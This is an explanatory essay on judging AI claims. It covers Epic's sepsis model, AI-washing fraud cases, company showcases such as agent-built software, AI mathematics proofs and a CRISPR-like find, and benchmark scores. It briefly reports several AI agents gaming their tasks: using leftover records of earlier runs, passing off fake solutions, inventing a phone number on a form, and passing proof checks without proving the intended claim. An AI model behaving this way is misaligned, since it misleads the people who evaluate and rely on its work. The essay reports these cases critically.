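Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, sold hospitals a model that recalculated every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on past patients at the University of Michigan's hospital for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

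Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model by measuring its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Across the 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation*, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

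An alert raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, only slightly above the 1.8 for the company announcement in the bug-fixing example. Checking eight patients to find one case of sepsis might still be worthwhile, because a check takes little effort and sepsis can be fatal. But doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 of the 6,971 patients with alerts, about one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time.

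The two AUC figures differ because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model got credit for finding sepsis that doctors had already found. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. A seller can report a figure honestly and still mislead buyers about what the product will do.

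These results are for an older version of the model, and they don't show that software can't predict sepsis. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had told them in a Teams meeting. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same systems, so Michigan's 0.63 was low. False alarms are still common. With the new model set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system.

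Epic's first sepsis model didn't work as advertised in Michigan, but it doesn't fit the second half of the definition of snake oil, that the product probably cannot work. This is probably because sepsis is much easier to predict than a teenager's grades. The relevant events are hours away, and hospitals are already measuring the patient's body.

### AI washing

Some products sold as AI contain little or no AI. AI washing means overstating how much a company uses AI or what its AI can do, and the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) treats it as a form of false advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles deceptive marketing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles deception of investors, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

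The best-known case is Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any shopping site. The Department of Justice announced his indictment in April 2025 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors alleged that the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were typing in the orders. They also alleged that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. According to the SEC's complaint, he claimed success rates of 93% to 97% and had engineers process orders by hand during demonstrations to investors (Nisli, 2026, *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*). The Justice Department's announcement notes that Saniger is presumed innocent.

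Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so prosecutors don't say the project was impossible. Agents built on frontier models can now fill in checkout forms on many sites. If the allegations are true, the claim about Nate's app was false at the time, but the case isn't evidence about today's shopping agents.

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* reports that the agency began more than a dozen further AI-washing cases in 2025. One of that year's cases was against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy, barely better than tossing a coin, and that Workado had trained the detector only to classify academic writing. As with Epic's model, accuracy in one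 setting was a poor guide to accuracy in another.

Cox Media Group and two partners sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service, which they said used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026), the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) made the settlement, which totals $930,000, final in August. In March, Air AI settled charges that it had misled entrepreneurs about earnings and refunds. The judgment was $18 million, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026), but the company's operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

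The SEC's recent cases mostly involve trading software. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Nathan Fuller?*, the SEC accused Fuller in May 2026 of raising about $12.3 million for AI trading bots that lacked the AI he had described. He spent only about 3% of the money on cryptocurrency. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes two more alleged frauds, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Cryptoaiml claimed 98% accuracy for its trading signals, but the SEC says it never made a trade. The article's third case is a settlement with GenesisAI, a marketplace for AI models. The SEC alleged that GenesisAI was never commercially viable and had invented its customer waiting list.

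### Signs of a product that doesn't work

These products all lacked a failure rate that outsiders could check, which is something a buyer can look for. Several of the sellers gave impressive numbers (98% for Workado and for Cryptoaiml, 93% to 97% for Nate), so a number alone isn't reassuring. A useful number comes with a description of the cases in the test, what counted as a failure, and who did the counting. Saniger allegedly said that the automation rate was a trade secret, which should worry an investor because a company whose product works usually wants to prove it.

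A missing comparison with a simple method is another warning sign. The entries in the Fragile Families Challenge look less impressive once you know that a simple model with four variables predicted nearly as well. For a sepsis alarm, the relevant comparison is with what doctors notice on their own, and for a birth forecast it is with what people say when asked about their plans. Sellers rarely offer these comparisons, but buyers can often make them from their own records.

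Buyers should also ask whether anyone without a stake in the product has tested it on people like those they serve. The Michigan researchers and Epic tested the same model and got very different results, partly because the researchers chose a definition of sepsis that mattered to patients.

Hidden human labour is the hardest sign to see from outside because it makes the product look good, as it did for Nate's customers, who received their shoes. An investor could have asked to see an order go through at 3 a.m., or a thousand orders at once, which a call centre would struggle to handle. Human judgement can also be hidden in the data. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so some of its apparent skill came from the doctors who had placed them.

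These signs are not proof, because many new products that work have no outside test yet, and plenty of good services openly use people to handle difficult cases. A missing test is weak evidence against a month-old product and much stronger evidence against one that hundreds of hospitals have used for years. A seller's refusal to allow a test counts more against a product than the lack of one.

### Why institutions buy them

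Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis alarm. The University of Michigan notes that sepsis is hard to diagnose and that the federal government judges hospitals on their sepsis rates, and guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. Epic already supplied software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, so many could add its model without finding a new supplier. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first model.

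Buyers can also find it hard to notice that a tool is failing. A hospital sees every alert, but it only learns about the patients the model missed if somebody later checks the records. An employer that rejects applicants because of a score never finds out how they would have done in the job. The small businesses that bought Active Listening could see whether customers came in, but not whether anyone had listened to a conversation.

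Lundberg and colleagues think much of the excitement about prediction in public policy comes from a belief that big data and machine learning produce accurate predictions as if by magic. Nisli says the AI label works as a "pricing mechanism" among investors, so a founder who exaggerates gets a higher valuation. An investor who suspects exaggeration may still buy in if they expect others to pay more later.

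Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers, before using a complex predictive model, ask whether it is accurate enough for the decision, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether the improvement is worth the extra cost. A hospital could answer all three questions for a sepsis alarm by running it for a few months with the alerts switched off and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients.

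### How much enforcement cases can tell us

Enforcement cases show that fraud exists, but they aren't a good guide to how common it is, because agencies choose which cases to bring, partly based on politics. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, in part because it "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Rytr was one of the original targets of Operation AI Comply. The FTC's complaint was that Rytr's writing tool could produce thousands of convincing fake reviews, so at least one case in that sweep involved a product that worked.

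Even the number of cases varies by source. Legal 500 says that the SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, yet the complaint against Fuller, which involved trading bots, came in May. Counts of investor lawsuits are also hard to interpret. The American Bar Association cites figures showing that AI-related class actions more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but more companies were also talking about AI, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that a company's claims were false.

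The cases also provide very little evidence about frontier models, because most of the products didn't contain one. According to the SEC, Fuller did use ChatGPT to help write a letter that falsely told investors their accounts had moved. To learn what share of AI products don't work as advertised, researchers would need to test a random sample of those on sale.

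## Company showcases and announced discoveries

Companies also publicise feats that no customer can buy yet, such as a team of agents writing an operating system or an unreleased model proving a theorem. A showcase like this is usually a single event that the company chose, set up and described itself. Its headline bundles several claims together, and some of them can be true while others are false. Five questions help to separate them:

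1. Is the result correct? A program has to run, and a proof has to be free of mistakes.
2. Is it new? Finding an answer in an old paper is a different achievement from working it out.
3. How much did people contribute? They may have chosen the approach, written long instructions or rescued the model when it got stuck.
4. How many attempts did it take? A company can try a hundred times and describe the one that worked.
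5. Does it carry over to other tasks? The feat may depend on something peculiar to the task, such as thousands of similar examples online.

Outsiders can often check whether a result is correct, and experts can judge whether it is new. But evidence of human help and failed attempts is usually in the company's own records, which it may not publish. Testing whether an ability carries over to other problems takes more trials, preferably by people who don't work for the company.

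### An operating system for $916.92

In May 2026 Google launched a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Antigravity 2.0, an app for running teams of agents. To demonstrate them, its engineers had the agents write an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files and devices. Google (2026) reported that 93 agents made 15,314 calls to the model and used about 2.6 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The finished system could run FreeDoom, a free version of the shooting game Doom. Google put the cost at $916.92 at its ordinary prices and said the system came "from a single prompt", with no human guidance or corrections.

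The system probably did run, because Google offered the same agent team that day to customers on its $200-a-month plan, who could have exposed a false claim fairly quickly. Google also listed what the system lacked, including decimal arithmetic and a way to isolate programs from each other, and admitted that experienced developers would have written better code.

Novelty is harder to judge. Google's post points out that undergraduates often write a basic operating system as a course project and that many examples are online, so the agents might have reproduced something they had seen. The post responds that the agents also built a small version of the game-playing program AlphaZero. That doesn't settle whether they reproduced the operating system, and AlphaZero has many public imitations too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note that Google reported no comparison between the agents' code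 and existing code.

The "single prompt" is the most misleading part of the claim, because Google's post later mentions that the prompting ran to "many thousands of lines". If most of those lines are general instructions for managing a team of agents, they would also help customers with other projects. If they explain in detail how to build an operating system, Google's engineers did much of the design. Outsiders can't tell which is true because Google didn't publish the lines.

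The project also took more than one run. The first time the agents produced a working system, they finished suspiciously fast because they were consulting records of earlier runs that the engineers had forgotten to delete. The engineers added measures against cheating and started again. Google doesn't say how many runs there were, and the $916.92 seems to cover only the last one. Rabanser and colleagues add that Google never defined human intervention. Its post describes software that restarts stuck agents, but doesn't make clear whether a person also restarted, approved or fixed anything during the final run.

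Rabanser and colleagues still give Google credit for publishing the exact cost and token count, which many companies leave out. They also think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. A reader objected in the comments that this conclusion doesn't follow, since the critique had just shown how little anyone could verify. The objection would be right if Google's post were the only evidence, but other teams have reported similar results, and some published their code, so Google's experiment needs to add only a little to an already fairly strong case.

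### Long tasks, run once

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose a name and some rules for this kind of test in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An open-world evaluation gives agents one task, or a few, that would take a person days or weeks. The agents work in realistic conditions, and people may help them past irrelevant obstacles, such as a website's test for robots. The evaluators judge the outcome mainly by reading the logs, which record everything the agents did.

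Benchmarks can't easily measure how well models do long, messy work, because such work rarely has the precise description and automatic check that a benchmark task needs. Running a $20,000 task hundreds of times to get an average would also be too expensive.

Several of the ten examples that Kapoor and colleagues survey show why the five questions matter. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but users complained that it could not compile "hello world", the first program most beginners write, without extra setup. The project was impressive as a test of whether agents can keep working productively on a well-defined task but less impressive as software to use, so its admirers and critics were partly talking about different things.

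In another example, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and tried to pass off fake solutions, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded when people guided it. A headline saying that Claude Code had done it would have been true, but it would have left out the most interesting findings, the fake solutions and the need for human guidance.

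The group's own first experiment tested whether an agent could publish an app in Apple's App Store, which involves certificates, forms, a privacy policy and a review by Apple's staff. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent had lost track of login details it already had. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which the researchers noticed only later.

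The experiment cost about $1,000, a little more than Google's operating system. Writing and submitting the app accounted for only about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. A headline could accurately have given either figure, but the smaller one would matter more to a spammer planning to submit a thousand apps. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

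Based on this work, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that evaluators should say exactly what they are measuring and what it implies. Evaluators should also decide what help people may give the agent, and record when and why they give it. They should do practice runs, report the cost, study and publish the logs, and consider monitoring the agent while it works. Google's post reports the cost but falls short on most of the other recommendations.

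Even a well-documented showcase can't establish which of two agents is better from a single run, because one agent's results can vary more between runs than the two agents differ. Showcases are most useful as early warnings that something has become possible.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025). The website listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

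The solutions were real, but they came from mathematicians' published work, so the claim that they were new was false. Asking to see one of the new proofs would have exposed this. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the posts disappeared. It also points out that the episode obscured the model's usefulness for finding relevant papers, which is hard because mathematicians often use different terms for the same idea. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that speeding up such searches was the most immediate use of AI in the field.

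Within a year, an OpenAI model did solve an Erdős problem. Smithsonian magazine describes the result as a clever solution to a question Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI used a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. The announcement sounded much like the one from October 2025, but this time the model had produced a new proof.

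### What a machine-checked proof settles

Many of the mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026 came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something the kernel has already checked. Language models can write fluent arguments that contain a subtle mistake, and the kernel rejects such arguments.

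When a computer checks a proof, readers don't need to trust its author, but somebody still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose a company says it has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If its code mistakenly counts every odd number as prime, the theorem becomes trivial, and a proof of it will pass the check. Reading the definitions and the final statement takes much less time than reading the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

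*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, recommends testing AI-generated code before relying on it. Models sometimes pass a check without doing what it was meant to verify, and the Lean checker has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Little doubt remains once several people have inspected the statement and run the proof through independent checkers.

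Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show who had the idea, whether the proof borrows from earlier work, or how many attempts failed. Failed attempts matter less for proofs than for test scores, because a proof that passes is valid even if it was the only success in a million tries. They still matter for estimating the cost and predicting how the model will do on the next problem.

Companies don't always report failed attempts. OpenAI said that for some of its answers to First Proof, a set of research problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts. In the summer of 2026 it announced ten results that its next model had found, with Lean proofs, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated the token cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who read that as the price per problem, noted that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems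 it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. This time it also said how many problems it had tried. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it thought significant enough. The 372 are about 9% of the total, and some are only partially solved. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000, so the 9% isn't a success rate for open problems in general. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model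 failed to solve as well.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, reflect only errors found within a day, when hardly anyone had read the papers. Because the manuscripts build on each other, one more mistake could invalidate several.

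None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, but code attached to a paper doesn't always prove what the paper claims. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. Xena calls that corollary impressive in its own right and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code did more.

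The remaining papers need human readers, and few people can read them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. It's therefore reasonable to believe that the release contains many new theorems and still doubt any particular paper without a Lean proof.

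A company can also overstate what a checked theorem achieves. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. It called this a piece of one of the Millennium Problems, seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the 1,147-page proof stayed private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties of the theory are also proved. Lean can't settle that argument, because it is about the theorem's significance, but the code let Woit pin down the gap between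 the theorem and the Millennium Problem within a day of its release.

### The argument over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another Millennium Problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with Lean code, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

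OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system and also details what people did. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Problems and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. When some agents solved a related problem about Euler's equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and found it 88 hours after the start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

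The rumours concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had been using several AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from their work, and whether their private Codex sessions had played any part. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted Alpöge left off the list of authors because he worked for a competitor. Bubeck denied this and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

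OpenAI says in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It also says that its Euler result is different, with no outside force, and acknowledges that the pair solved their version first.

Outsiders can't settle whether private data helped, because the relevant records are inside OpenAI, but some of the dispute doesn't depend on them. OpenAI says it began because of a rumour, and knowing that a problem may be within reach helps. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. A fair summary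 is that OpenAI's system proved the theorem, with people steering it and an existing human strategy to build on.

A month earlier, mathematicians made a similar complaint about credit in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). They accused OpenAI of using earlier ideas without citing them, and the company promised small updates to the paper. Poor citation makes a result look newer than it is, even if every step is correct.

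The Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper, according to a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem therefore still holds, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the proof works are reading an argument that the computer didn't check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

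On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person reading full time at ten lines a minute about 14 years to read.

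Nobody had to read the whole proof to check it. Several people ran independent checks, and the next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published jointly by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had contained a formal statement of the hypothesis for years, so checkers could compare the end of the proof with a statement people had already written. Further checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed the original proof, an extension to a larger family of functions, and a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which one person could read in about three weeks.

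The proof also confirms the claim in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where the "real part", one of a zero's two coordinates, exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part at exactly 1/2, so the claim is true whether or not the manuscript's own argument works.

The certificate doesn't record how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product, though his account also reduces his own credit. A full record of the conversations would be better evidence.

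Some evidence suggests that the ability carries over to other problems. Smithsonian magazine notes that Alpöge had already used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, and he and Buckmaster had used several models on fluids. Three successes in different areas are unlikely to come from a lucky match between model and problem, but they are weaker evidence of what a mathematician without Alpöge's skill could do with the same model.

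### An enzyme system that others may have found first

Biologists can't check a discovery with proof-checking software such as Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the new system does. Finding out would take laboratory experiments. Until then, the claim that Claude found an interesting pattern in the databases is much better supported than any suggestion that the system will be useful.

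Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

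If the two groups worked independently, the match makes the finding more likely to be correct, because an accident in the data is less likely to mislead two groups than one. It would also mean that Claude's agents had matched the work of specialists, even though they weren't the first to see the pattern. If information passed from one group to the other, the match adds little evidence that the finding is right, and it undermines the claim that Claude made the discovery by itself. Dated drafts from Copenhagen and the complete instructions Anthropic gave its agents would help decide between these explanations. It would also help to know how many other promising patterns the agents reported and how many of those did not hold up.

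As in Buckmaster's dispute, researchers had typed unpublished work into a product whose maker then announced something close to it. The two cases show that outsiders can rarely confirm a company's claim that its model found something by itself. They don't show that the companies used the researchers' work. Researchers close to a discovery are also the people most likely to be using the best models, so some coincidences will happen.

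### Claude Mythos and software flaws

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but held it back from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Podcast host Rob Wiblin cited a widely shared figure from the announcement, saying that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Anthropic's previous model.

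*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the missing test conditions. Anthropic used a set-up that mimicked Firefox but lacked some of its critical defences. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed, and without them Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Since the 4.4% comes from Anthropic's own tests, the exaggeration lay mostly in repeating the larger number without it.

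The smaller number isn't reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. At 4.4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. But the test left out some of Firefox's defences, so neither figure is an estimate of how often Mythos could break into a real user's browser.

The post's other arguments are weaker. It cites an analysis by AISLE, a security company, which found that much smaller models could spot many of the same flaws. Replies to the post pointed out that AISLE's business depends on the harness mattering more than the model. AISLE had also given the models selected excerpts of code, and recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole browser. One reply defended AISLE, whose system had been finding real flaws for months. That suggests good harnesses matter a great deal, but Mythos could still be a big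 improvement.

The post also suggested that Anthropic might be building excitement before selling shares. This is possible, but another reply argued that it would have been an odd bluff. Anthropic had said it found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and the affected developers would soon have noticed if no reports came.

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, and attributes the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). These totals cover every company's models and don't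 measure Mythos in particular, but they support the broader claim that AI can now find flaws in bulk.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the rest may be recent, minor or mistaken, so the low figure may reflect maintainers' limited time as much as the quality of the reports.

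VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. Because the total number of recorded flaws has doubled, this implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The increase is serious for the organisations affected, but much smaller than a reader might have expected from Mythos, which supposedly broke into browsers 72% of the time.

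### How much an old exaggeration should count

A reader who remembers the ten Erdős problems might distrust OpenAI's next mathematical announcement. Suppose this reader would otherwise have given the new claim a 50% chance of being true, but halves the odds because of the company's record, which leaves 33%. Then the company publishes a Lean proof, and independent mathematicians confirm that it proves the right statement. If this evidence is 1,000 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the reader should end up at 99.8%. A reader who had not halved the odds should end up at 99.9%.

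A company's record matters much more when nobody can check its claims. Suppose the company says that its model worked with almost no human help, but doesn't publish the logs. If that statement is only 1.5 times more likely when true than when false, the forgiving reader ends up 60% confident that it is true, and the suspicious reader 43%. Google's "single prompt" claim is of this kind, as is any account of how a proof was produced that rests only on the company's word.

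Models also change faster than the companies that announce them. The exaggeration of October 2025 was evidence that GPT-5 hadn't solved those ten problems. It was also evidence about the habits of people at OpenAI, some of whom will write the next announcement. But it was very poor evidence about later models, and anyone who concluded from it that AI couldn't produce new mathematics was wrong within a year. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by treating the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as verification of the unchecked papers among OpenAI's 722.

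## Benchmark scores

Models are easier to compare on benchmarks than in showcases, because every model gets the same tasks. But a score still depends on choices that rarely appear in headlines.

To produce a score, testers collect a set of tasks and decide what counts as success on each one. They connect the model to a harness and limit its time and computing power. Then they run the model on every task, once or several times, and a program, a person or another model marks the results. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

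Changing any of these choices can change the score. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares published results for 34 models. It includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice, with the same training but different amounts of computing power to answer questions. With more computing power, the model's score on hard science questions rose by 7.8 points relative to its coding score.

Amin also notes that most published frontier scores come from the developers, and that independent checks follow weeks or months after a release. The first headlines about a new model therefore nearly always rely on its developer's figures.

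### How scores mislead

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's 200 questions right without having seen them. If 40 of the questions and their answers were in its training data and it memorized them, it would get those 40 right plus 96 of the other 160, and score 68%.

Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret or by writing new ones after the model's training ends. *WildClawBench*, a set of 60 tasks for agents, loads the answers and marking scripts only after the agent has finished, so it can't look them up during the test. However, anyone can download the benchmark, so a developer could still train a later model on it.

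A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. This isn't necessarily cheating, but it raises the score faster than the ability people think it measures.

Publishing the best of many runs also inflates a score. In the earlier example, the best of 20 runs was 3.7 points too high. Luck affects scores more on small benchmarks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically differ from 50% by about 6 points.

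A company that runs thirty benchmarks and shows only its ten best results can give a false impression even if every bar in its chart is accurate. A chart can also exaggerate small differences if its axis doesn't start at zero. When the axis starts at 78%, the bar for 81% is three times as tall as the bar for 79%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum, or to each other, that their scores no longer show which is better. In Amin's data, which end in March 2026, the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Their scores on the science questions differed by up to 9.1 points. Saturation can also hide progress. If a model already scores 97%, its successor can gain at most 3 points, however much better it is.

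Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are often the ones developers find easiest to train on. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model when it succeeds, which requires a quick and reliable way to check its work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the three measures on which progress sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

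### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

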